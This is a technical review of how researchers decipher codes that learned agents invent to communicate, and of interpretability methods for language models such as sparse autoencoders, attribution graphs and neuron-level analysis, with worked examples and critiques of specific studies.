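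The design does not support this conclusion. Each agent can see the treasure and its own position, no cell is more than eight moves from a corner, and "stay" is an available action. Both agents could therefore walk to the treasure and wait, finishing within eight steps without sending any messages. Some random moves during training would add a little to this, but nowhere near 20 steps. Both groups had failed to learn this simple strategy, so the difference between them could reflect how training went and have little to do with the quality of the codes.

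The experiment did not include a group of agents with no communication channel, which would have helped to settle this. *HiComm* (2026) shows why such a baseline matters. In one of its tests, agents that could not communicate already earned 1,436 points, 81% of the 1,763 earned by agents that could see everything. Three quite different communication methods scored between 1,517 and 1,623, and this narrow range made them hard to tell apart.

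In Zhang's thought experiment, agents develop a private code and then have to switch to a readable one. The actual experiment used two separately trained groups, so no agent had to switch.

Some of the reported figures are also impossible. Four symbols can carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits each, yet Zhang reports an entropy of 2.6 bits for the learned code. Two of its symbols accounted for 77% of use, which limits the entropy to about 1.78 bits. The designed code used its symbols about equally, which should give about 2 bits, but the reported figure is 1.8. The conclusion claims "50.5% fewer steps", but going from 43.2 to 28.7 is a reduction of about 34%; 43.2 is 50.5% more than 28.7. These errors are a reason not to rely on the step counts, though they don't prove the counts wrong.

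### Designed and learned codes with the same two bits

A fairer test would give the designed and learned codes the same capacity, in a task where messages matter. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, ran such a test in three simulated robot tasks. In each, the sender can see which of four possible goals is correct, but the receiver cannot. The sender may transmit 2 bits per decision, exactly enough to identify one of the four goals. The designed sender uses those bits to name the correct goal, while the learned sender has four symbols with no assigned meanings.

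The tasks differ in how far the two robots affect each other physically:

- In the uncoupled task, a flying observer guides a ground vehicle that it cannot touch.
- In the partially coupled task, two robot arms carry a bar that they hold by friction. The researchers hid the bar's position from the receiver, which could otherwise have followed the bar without needing a message.
- In the rigidly coupled task, two humanoid robots carry a box by fixed handles, and each can feel where the other is going.

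| Task | No messages | Learned code | Designed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| Partially coupled | 0.494 | 0.562 | 0.936 |
| Rigidly coupled | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The figures are average success rates over 25 training runs. With rigid coupling, messages made no difference. In the uncoupled task, both codes worked almost perfectly. The zero for silent agents in that task is misleading because they learned to stand still, whereas a hand-written controller that guessed a goal succeeded 24.2% of the time. In the partially coupled task, the designed code did far better than the learned code, which was not significantly better than silence. Both senders had the same 2-bit capacity, so capacity cannot explain the gap between the two codes.

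Other learning methods did not close the gap. A method called RIAL reached 0.691 in the partially coupled task, which was better than no communication but well below 0.936. Changing how the training algorithm assigned credit for success gave 0.531.

One explanation is that the receiver gains nothing by responding to the symbols until the sender uses them consistently, and the sender gains nothing by being consistent until the receiver responds. Chauhan and Bera investigated this with a warm start. They took networks from a run with the designed sender, in which the receiver had already learned to act on messages, and made the sender learn its own code from scratch. Success rose from 0.562 to 0.857. Of the 25 runs, 16 improved, 2 got worse and 7 stayed the same.

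The warm start shows that the learned channel can carry a good code and that further training does not destroy it. Chauhan and Bera conclude that the difficulty lies in discovering the code. That is plausible, but both robots also kept their movement skills and had twice as much training in total, so the size of the improvement can't be attributed to the trained listener alone. Chauhan and Bera acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they tested only one family of training algorithms, with 15 million steps per run. A longer search might find codes that theirs missed.

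The comparison also favours the designed code because the researchers knew that the receiver lacked only the goal, and 2 bits were exactly enough to identify it. People often don't know what a message should contain, and in those cases a learned code might do better. The experiment shows that reward doesn't reliably find a code as good as a human-designed one, but it doesn't show that designed codes are better in general.

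Chauhan and Bera also proved the result mentioned earlier, that an optimal message tracks the receiver's advantage. Let H be everything the sender has observed, M the message, and U any random numbers that both agents share. Let Ψ (psi) be a summary of H that keeps only what bears on the receiver's choice: what the receiver is likely to know already, and how much it would gain from each response. If the limit on bits is a real constraint, then for an optimal code

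I(H; M | Ψ, U) = 0

In words, anyone who knew Ψ would learn nothing more about the sender's observations from the message. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal message did contain something extra. The sender could then choose its message at random from those it normally sends for the same Ψ. The receiver would do equally well, but the message would carry less information, so the original code was not optimal.

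Describing the world accurately can therefore be a poor use of a narrow channel. In a small example that Chauhan and Bera could solve exactly, the best code scored 1, compared with 0.80 without communication. A code that described the sender's situation as accurately as possible scored 0.906, losing 47% of the gain from communication. The percentage applies only to this example, but the theorem covers any code that uses scarce bits for details the receiver can't use.

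The learned code in the uncoupled task seems to mix descriptions of the goal's location with steering instructions. Knowing the symbol improved guesses about which sector held the goal by 17.6 percentage points, compared with always naming the most common sector. It improved guesses about which way the vehicle had to steer by 16.7 points.

Agents from different training runs could not understand one another. In the uncoupled task, their success rate was 0.980 with the partner they trained with (self-play) but 0.144 with a partner from a different run (cross-play). The controller that guesses without any message succeeded at a rate of 0.242, so using a code from another run was worse than having no message.

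Chauhan and Bera looked for a table that would translate one run's symbols into another's. If the runs had differed only in their names for the four sectors, such a table would have restored the lost success. The best single table recovered only about 17% of it, compared with 9% for a deliberately scrambled control. Allowing the table to change with the situation recovered 15%. Chauhan and Bera had proved that, under certain conditions, all optimal codes are relabelled versions of one another, but the experiment could not test that theorem properly because two of the four situations they distinguished hardly ever occurred. Still, the tables' poor results suggest that the runs differed in more than their labels. The runs had probably also divided up the task in different ways, in which case a dictionary from one would be of little use for reading another.

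## How researchers have deciphered messages between agents

Separate training runs often produce different codes, so researchers usually have to decipher each one from scratch. Some methods give a single number for how orderly a code is, while others translate messages into English sentences. Every method can find only the kinds of meaning its designers thought to look for, which is one reason a fluent translation can be wrong.

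### Whether similar objects get similar messages

Topographic similarity, a widely used measure of structure, is the correlation between how much pairs of objects differ and how much their messages differ. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, took the measure from earlier research on language evolution.

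Suppose two codes name the same four objects:

| Object | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | AC | AC |
| Red square | AD | BD |
| Blue circle | BC | AD |
| Blue square | BD | BC |

For every pair of objects, we count the properties that differ and the symbols that differ:

| Pair | Properties | Symbols, code 1 | Symbols, code 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
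| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The score is the rank correlation between the properties column and a symbols column. It is 1 for code 1 and −0.5 for code 2.

Code 2 still follows a simple rule that a person could learn in a minute. The first symbol gives the shape (A for circle, B for square), and C means red after A but blue after B. In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) found that most measures of structure fail on codes in which a message's meaning is not just the sum of its parts' separate meanings.

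The score also depends on how researchers measure the differences. In *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019), one perfectly compositional language scored from 0.24 to 1.00 under four combinations of distance measures. Under the combination that produced the 0.24 score, a learned language scored 0.65. *Emergent Communication* (2022) reports that, in tests with photographs, codes that worked better on new images did not score higher.

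Even a perfect score doesn't show what each symbol means. If the symbols for red and blue in code 1 were swapped, its score would still be 1, so someone would have to check which objects the messages went with to notice that a dictionary had the colours reversed. The score also doesn't measure anything about the receiver.

### Whether messages have any effect

A message can reveal what the sender sees or plans and still make no difference to the receiver. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found a clear case of this in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. In each round, two agents saw a new table of random payoffs, sent each other one symbol, and then acted at the same time. With two actions to choose from, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.20, well above the level for random messages. An observer might have translated one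 symbol as "I will take the first action".

The researchers then trained new agents and replaced their messages with random symbols before the other agent saw them. The original messages could not have helped, but the mutual information between them and the senders' actions was still 0.20.

This happened because each agent used the same hidden layers to choose its action and its message. Those layers learned to separate situations by the action each one called for, so the messages reflected the same distinction, even when the researchers never trained the message output. When they gave the messages a separate network, the figure fell to 0.03.

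Lowe and colleagues tested directly whether messages affected the receiver's actions. They computed how the receiver's action probabilities changed with each message the sender could have sent, while holding fixed everything else the receiver saw. The message made practically no difference in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight.

Switching off the channel is a less reliable test of whether the receiver uses the messages, because networks can fail on unfamiliar input, such as a row of zeros, even if the messages had carried nothing useful. Correlating messages with the receiver's actions can mislead too. For example, a sender might always truthfully announce its next action, and the receiver might always pick the best reply. The best reply depends on the payoffs, which are random, so each message leads to each reply equally often, and the correlation is zero even though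 the receiver uses every message.

Knowing that a symbol affects the receiver isn't enough to know what it means to either agent. In work by Kondylidis and colleagues, agents could coordinate perfectly while using symbols in opposite ways. The researchers checked whether the sender would have responded to its own symbol as the receiver did. The same check could show that a dictionary fits only one of the two agents.

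### Matching a message to a phrase that creates the same beliefs

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) translated agents' vector messages, which they called neuralese, into English. They had no paired examples to learn from because nobody speaks both languages. But they could collect the phrases people used when playing the same games as the agents or describing the same pictures.

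To translate a vector that an agent sends, Andreas and colleagues looked for the phrase that would leave a listener with the same beliefs as the vector would. They did not simply pick the phrase that people use most often in the situations where the agent sends that vector, because people say things like "not sure" in all sorts of situations.

Let x_a be what the sender sees, x_b what the listener sees, and z the message. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief about what the sender sees is

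β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) ∝ p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b)

The best translation of z is the phrase z′ that minimises

q(z, z′) = E[ KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/p′), which is zero when the two beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. E averages over the situations in which the two messages are likely.

Suppose a vector leads the listener to believe that another car is heading north with probability 0.8, east with probability 0.1 and south with probability 0.1. If hearing "going north" leads to probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the divergence between the two sets of beliefs is 0.04. If hearing "hello" leaves all three directions equally likely, the divergence is 0.46. "Going north" is the better translation because its divergence is lower, even if people say "hello" more often.

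The translation that best matches beliefs may not lead the listener to act correctly. In an example from Andreas and colleagues, one language has a word for each of three shapes, and the other can only distinguish shapes with few sides from shapes with many. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the shape. The most accurate translation of "hexagon" is "many", but only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the correct lever. Andreas and colleagues chose accuracy because they wanted people to understand the agents. They also proved that, in a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, an ideal listener loses at most √(2D) in expected reward if q, the divergence between beliefs, is at most D. This guarantee is loose, since even a small divergence of 0.04 allows a loss of about 0.28.

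They tested the translations by asking a listener which of two situations the speaker had been in. Guessing would succeed half the time.

| Game | Direction | Most common phrase | Same beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Neuralese to English | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Colours | English to neuralese | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Bird photographs | Neuralese to English | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Bird photographs | English to neuralese | 0.55 | 0.60 |
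| Driving | Neuralese to English | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Driving | English to neuralese | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Belief matching performed best in every comparison. In the colour game, the translations scored higher than people's own descriptions, which scored 0.83. However, the English-speaking listener was a statistical model, which agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on birds and driving.

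In another driving test, the researchers paired the agent with recorded human games, replaying a person's moves and translating that person's messages for the agent. The players completed 67% of games with either translation method and 64% with randomly chosen translations. Completing the game therefore hardly depended on the translation, so it is a poor test of whether the translation was right.

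The guessing test is better at exposing errors, but a vague phrase can still pass if the two options are very different. More similar options would make the test stricter. The method must also choose from a fixed list, which for the birds contained 50 common two-word phrases. If none of them describes what a vector stands for, the method still returns the nearest one. A high q for even the best phrase would suggest that this had happened.

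### Translating without paired examples

Belief matching needs human messages linked to the situations in which people used them. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, used a set of agents' messages and a set of English captions, without telling the translator which messages and captions belonged together. The sender saw a photograph and sent six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and the receiver picked the photograph from ten candidates. There were four versions of the game, with different wrong candidates:

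- **Random:** any photographs.
- **Inter-category:** photographs from nine different categories, none of them the target's.
- **Supercategory:** photographs from the same broad group, such as a cow when the target is a giraffe.
- **Category:** photographs from the same category, such as other giraffes.

The researchers built the translator by training a language model on English and then adapting it to the agents' messages. In the final step, back-translation, the model translated text into the other language and learned to recover the original from the translation. It also learned to repair corrupted text.

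| Game | Receiver's accuracy | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-category | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Category | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Random | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Supercategory | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

BLEU measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference text, here the closest of five human captions. The CLIP score is a model's estimate of how well a text fits an image. Human captions had a CLIP score of 0.29, so the best translations closed only about 29% of the gap between the untrained agents' score and the human one. The same translation method reached a BLEU of 5.65 on Chinese captions, although it had far fewer of them to train on.

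Levy and colleagues suggest that inter-category messages translated best because the sender had to identify the kind of thing in the picture, as in a caption. The supercategory game produced the most varied messages, which were the hardest to translate.

Some translations were fluent but wrong. One ended with "and a mouse" although the photograph contained no mouse. The researchers think the model had learned to produce captions of a certain length and added the phrase to fill this one out.

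Levy and colleagues suspect that agents in the category game told giraffes apart by features such as camera angle and background. A translator that has learned to write captions may turn such a message into a sentence about a giraffe that misses these features but scores well because the human captions also mention giraffes. The low scores for untrained agents don't rule this out. A tougher comparison would pair each message with a fluent caption from another, similar photograph.

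For future work, Levy and colleagues propose translating messages into English and back, then checking whether the receiver still understands them. This would detect lost information but could miss mistranslations. Because the same model translates in both directions, it could write "zebra" for every giraffe and still recover the original message. Asking a person to pick the photograph from the English alone would reveal the error.

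### Extracting rules and dictionaries

Researchers who have a list of each image's properties can look for the symbols that go with them. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, automated this search:

1. Group the messages by one property of the image, such as the shape on the left.
2. In each group, find the positions where the symbol never changes.
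3. If several positions vary together, record their combinations.
4. Discard any position that has the same symbol in every group.

They tested ASRD on a game in which a receiver picked an image from several candidates. One set of images showed two shapes in one of four spatial arrangements. In one version of the training, seven of the ten positions in a message never changed:

13-12-X-10-10-10-10-10-Y-Z

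The other three contained the information. For example, 10-10-10 meant that both shapes were filled in but different from each other. ASRD found no rule for the spatial arrangement, and Vanderplaetse and colleagues conclude that the messages did not convey it. This is plausible because the receivers were right only 23.5% of the time. But ASRD requires a symbol to be constant across a group, so it would miss a symbol that marked an arrangement in 95% of messages. A better test would be to ask the receiver to choose between two images that differed only in arrangement.

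The agents did much better on real photographs of people, animals and round objects, with 94% to 95% accuracy, but their codes were harder to break into parts. Topographic similarity was close to zero. For one sender, a whole pattern of 4s and 18s corresponded to skateboarding, and neither symbol meant anything on its own. Vanderplaetse and colleagues report how many rules ASRD found, but a rule can fit the images it was found in by coincidence. Using the rules to predict messages about new images would show which ones hold more generally.

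The CSAR algorithm, from Boldt and Mortensen's *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025), does not need perfectly constant symbols. It finds the pair of symbol string and meaning with the highest mutual information, adds the pair to a dictionary, removes it from the data, and repeats. In one code, it matched 32 with "circle" and 3-12-3 with "blue or yellow".

Learned codes have no known dictionary to check results against, so Boldt and Mortensen tested CSAR on artificial languages whose dictionaries they knew. It clearly beat the older methods they tried, but did worst when there was little data, when strings overlapped, or when the code was not compositional. They also ran it on English captions of photographs, where it got most of the common words right but matched "sink" with toothbrushes. This kind of error is typical because the two often appear in the same photograph, and a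 photograph of a sink without a toothbrush would reveal it.

Boldt and Mortensen examined five learned codes. In all five, it was more common for one meaning to have several strings than for one string to have several meanings. They note that this fits the wastefulness that Chaabouni and colleagues had found.

### A code that people can partly read

Some learned codes are easier to interpret. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) trained a sender to describe a photograph with one of 2,048 symbols, and a receiver to pick out that photograph among 128 candidates. In some runs, the researchers randomly cropped, recoloured or blurred the photographs during training so that the two agents saw different versions of the same picture. They also varied whether the agents shared the network that processed images.

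Researchers repeated Bouchacourt and Baroni's test with random noise to find out whether the agents relied on low-level details. They also measured how well the symbols matched human categories, using mutual information on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Photographs in training | Image network | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on noise | Match with categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 84.7% | Not significant |
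| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |
| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 |

Random guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. Agents trained on altered photographs could not communicate about noise at all, and their symbols matched human categories best. The less readable codes scored about ten points higher on photographs, but shorter messages can't explain the difference because every message was one symbol long. Both agents saw identical photographs in this test, so they could easily succeed by matching low-level details.

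The readable symbols rarely corresponded to single English words. One seemed to stand for birds on branches, another for dogs indoors, and another for objects glowing in the dark. Dessì and colleagues call the code "partially interpretable" but did not test whether people could use it. These labels come from looking at a few pictures that share a symbol, so they could easily be wrong. If "birds on branches" is right, the receiver should pick a bird on a branch over one on the ground when it gets that symbol.

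## How one network packs many concepts together, and methods for separating them

A message between agents is already divided into symbols, but each number in a network's activation may respond to several unrelated things. In the image model InceptionV1, for example, one number rose for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

A neural network represents properties of its input, called features, often as directions in its activations. The usual explanation for how it fits so many is superposition, which means storing more features than an activation has dimensions (the numbers it contains) by letting their directions overlap. The tools researchers have built to separate these features find many meaningful ones, but they also lose information, and two training runs can produce quite different lists of features. Since October 2026, several researchers have argued that the individual neurons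 of language models were mostly readable all along. Their evidence about single neurons is fairly strong, but a large model uses so many neurons for each word that nobody can yet explain a whole prediction by reading them.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to record whether a passage mentions a horse, a violin or a volcano, but has only two numbers to do it with. It can give each feature a direction, with 120° between them:

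horse = (1, 0)
violin = (−0.5, 0.87)
volcano = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the directions of whatever the passage mentions. To score a feature, a later layer multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the products. It then sets negative scores to zero, as the small network at the start of this report did.

| Passage mentions | Activation | Scores (horse, violin, volcano) | After the cut |
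|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Horse and violin | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that appears alone comes back exactly. Two together each come back at half strength, and all three cancel out and vanish.

No English word describes what either number measures. The first goes up for horses and down for violins and volcanoes, while the second goes up for violins and down for volcanoes. Someone studying the second number might waste a lot of time looking for a connection between violins and volcanoes. Knowing the directions for the three concepts would make most activations easy to read, just as a codebook makes a compressed message readable.

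### Why the trade pays for rare features

The network could instead give horses and violins a dimension each and always report that there is no volcano. If each feature appears independently with probability p, the network makes an error of 1 whenever a volcano appears, so the average squared error is p.

The triangle makes errors only when features coincide. Exactly two appear with probability 3p²(1 − p), at a cost of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. All three appear with probability p³, at a cost of 3. The average is

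0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

| How often each feature appears | Error, volcano ignored | Error, triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.00015 |

Sharing is slightly worse for common features, but it cuts the error by a factor of about 66 for features that appear 1% of the time. Most things a text might mention are far rarer than that.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks find such arrangements through ordinary training. Each network had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss weighted some features more heavily than others.

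A network with two dimensions for five features stored more of them as they became rarer. When all five were always present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues point out that the best arrangement for three equally rare and equally important features is an equilateral triangle.

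The cut at zero makes this possible. For a network without it, the loss behaves like

Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ is its importance. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second, taken over all pairs of different features, is the cost of interference, and it rises whenever two directions overlap. Without the cut, a horse on its own would produce false scores of −0.5 for violin and volcano, so superposition would never be worthwhile. With the cut, those errors disappear.

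Large networks have room for far more concepts than this example suggests. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. The interference between any two of these directions can be very small.

Elhage and colleagues also found that the network represented features at right angles where possible if they tended to occur together, and in opposite directions if they never did. Features that never occur together can share a number without interfering with each other. But this makes the number harder for a person to interpret, because the concepts that share it are likely to be unrelated.

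These were tiny networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. A number might also respond to several concepts without superposition. For example, two features could lie at right angles to each other in two dimensions but at 45° to the coordinates, so that both numbers respond to both features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which such mixing arose by accident, from noise or from the way the network was trained.

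### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If superposition is the problem, the remedy is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Researchers record the activations of a finished model as it reads a great deal of text, then train the autoencoder on them. It handles each activation a in two steps:

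1. The encoder multiplies a by a table of weights, adds a constant for each feature, and turns negative results into zero. This gives every feature i a strength fᵢ. The list of features is usually much longer than the activation.
2. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds everything up, along with a constant vector b:

â = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to lower

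loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strengths of the features, so training pushes most of them to zero for any given activation. A larger λ means fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The directions must have a fixed length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. Some newer versions have no penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

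In the horse example, most activations lie along three rays because the features usually appear alone. The autoencoder can find those rays without any information about horses because it relies on the features being rare, just as the original network did.

The directions, or features, come without names, so a person or a language model labels each one by reading the passages where it was strongest and writing a description such as "mentions of horses". They can test the label by using it to predict the feature's strength in new passages, or by artificially raising the feature's strength and checking whether the model's output changes to match the label. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they set it to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

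The largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, too many for people to label by hand. Goodfire, an interpretability company, automated the labelling when it trained an autoencoder for Meta's Llama-3-8B. It also found that training on chat conversations gave the most useful features for chat applications, so the choice of text affects which features an autoencoder finds.

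### Attribution graphs

A list of active features shows what a model represents at one point, but not how it got from the question to the answer. Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, are meant to trace those steps. The earlier finding that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths came from this method.

Most language models are transformers. In a transformer, attention layers move information between words, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process the information at each word. Both kinds of layer add their results to a running total called the residual stream. When researchers refer to a model's neurons, they usually mean the hidden units of its MLP layers.

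To build a graph, the researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features predict the output of the MLP layers. They run a prompt, list the active features, and add error terms for what the features don't reproduce. They hold the attention patterns fixed, so the effect of one feature on a later one is the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight connecting them. Then they remove the weak links and group similar features by hand.

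The researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which, together with features for "capital", led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because the researchers made the change in the original model, not just in the graph.

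Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes chosen from that quarter. Because the method treats attention as fixed, it also can't explain why the model moved information from one word to another.

### Problems with the feature lists

Different autoencoders trained on the same model often find different features, which weakens the case for treating any one autoencoder's features as the model's natural dictionary. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. About 30% of the features were shared between runs. Some other types of autoencoder were more consistent.

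The length of the list of features matters too. In the same year, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The horse example suggests why this happens. If a passage mentions a horse and a violin, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the two correct features rebuild it with a total strength of 2. But the activation has length 1, so an autoencoder with a spare place in its list could add a "horse and violin" feature in exactly that direction and rebuild the activation with a total strength of 1. The sparsity penalty is smaller for the combined feature, so training favors it even though the network has no such concept. A longer list leaves room for more of these combinations, so an unfamiliar feature may come from the autoencoder and not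 from the model.

The features also leave out information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) reports that when researchers replaced a model's activations with the reconstructed ones, its predictions usually became only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power, at least with the methods available at the time. Papers tended to obscure this by reporting the increase in loss on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing loss takes more computing power the lower it already is.

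A more basic worry is that the features may not reflect what a model has learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the field to a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They point out that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. This may be because text itself consists of many rare features, which random layers largely preserve. A label such as "mentions of horses" could then accurately describe the text without describing the model's computation. Meloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives, of which a random network is an obvious first choice.

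Interventions offer some protection, since forcing a feature in a random network would not produce sensible changes in its output, but they can also mislead. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector, a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It steered the model towards four different tasks depending on the strength applied. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered for one task but, added together, steered for an unrelated third. If a direction always stood for one concept, applying it more strongly should only produce more of that concept. Although Hewitt trained these vectors to behave oddly, and models may not normally store concepts this way, they show that a successful intervention at one strength isn't enough to establish what a direction means.

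### Are the features useful anyway?

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested autoencoder features on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared them with probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect one property from a network's activations. A simple probe on the full activation was almost perfect, even on kinds of request that were not in its training data. A single autoencoder feature did much worse. A combination of about 20 features fitted the training examples but generalized less well to new kinds of request. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the team decided to make this line of research a lower priority.

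In that comparison, researchers already knew what to look for and had labelled examples. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argued that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. The Google DeepMind team also thought autoencoders could still be useful for exploration. A probe for harmful intent will never reveal that a model is tracking something its developers had not thought of. Auditors have used autoencoder features to search for such surprises, and researchers have compared these features with plain-sentence descriptions for the same purpose.

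Leo Gao and Neel Nanda both replied to Bushnaq's criticism. Gao agreed that loss should be measured in terms of computing power, but added that reconstruction and how well people can explain when each feature is active both matter. Nanda thought nobody yet knew how to evaluate autoencoders, but guessed that they could be useful despite their flaws. This is a reasonable defence of using autoencoders to generate hypotheses, but not of treating their features as a complete list of what a model represents.

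According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away to some extent from its former main aim of decomposing models fully into interpretable components. Over the past year it has shifted towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as investigating misbehaviour and monitoring reasoning that models don't write down.

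### The return to single neurons

The case for autoencoders rested on the belief that trying to interpret neurons directly was hopeless. An OpenAI project in 2023 supported this belief, finding about 1.7% of neurons interpretable even by its most generous measure.

Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged this belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026). They found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. They also used neurons alone to trace how a model processes the question about cities, states and capitals, without training a second network.

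In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had started the OpenAI project, published a much broader criticism, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It reports on audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. In many current models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs can have different functions. Cammarata counts each sign separately and calls it a pole.

| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
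|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict judge could count as several jobs. Cammarata thinks the exact number matters less than whether the things a neuron responds to are related.

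When a neuron responds to different things, Cammarata thinks it usually began by responding to one and gradually added related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw the neuron only after training would think the combination was arbitrary.

Cammarata also went back to InceptionV1, the source of the neuron for cats and cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata then trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions stood for broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger model had several for different kinds. If lack of space forced unrelated concepts together, the small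 versions should have been the hardest to interpret. This is the best evidence in the essay against superposition in neurons, though it comes from image models.

### How well do descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour?

The random networks showed that a plausible label isn't enough. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more rigorous tests on an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts, which means it has many separate groups of neurons and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

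Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these groups to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so the model relies mostly on neurons' strong activations. Then AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

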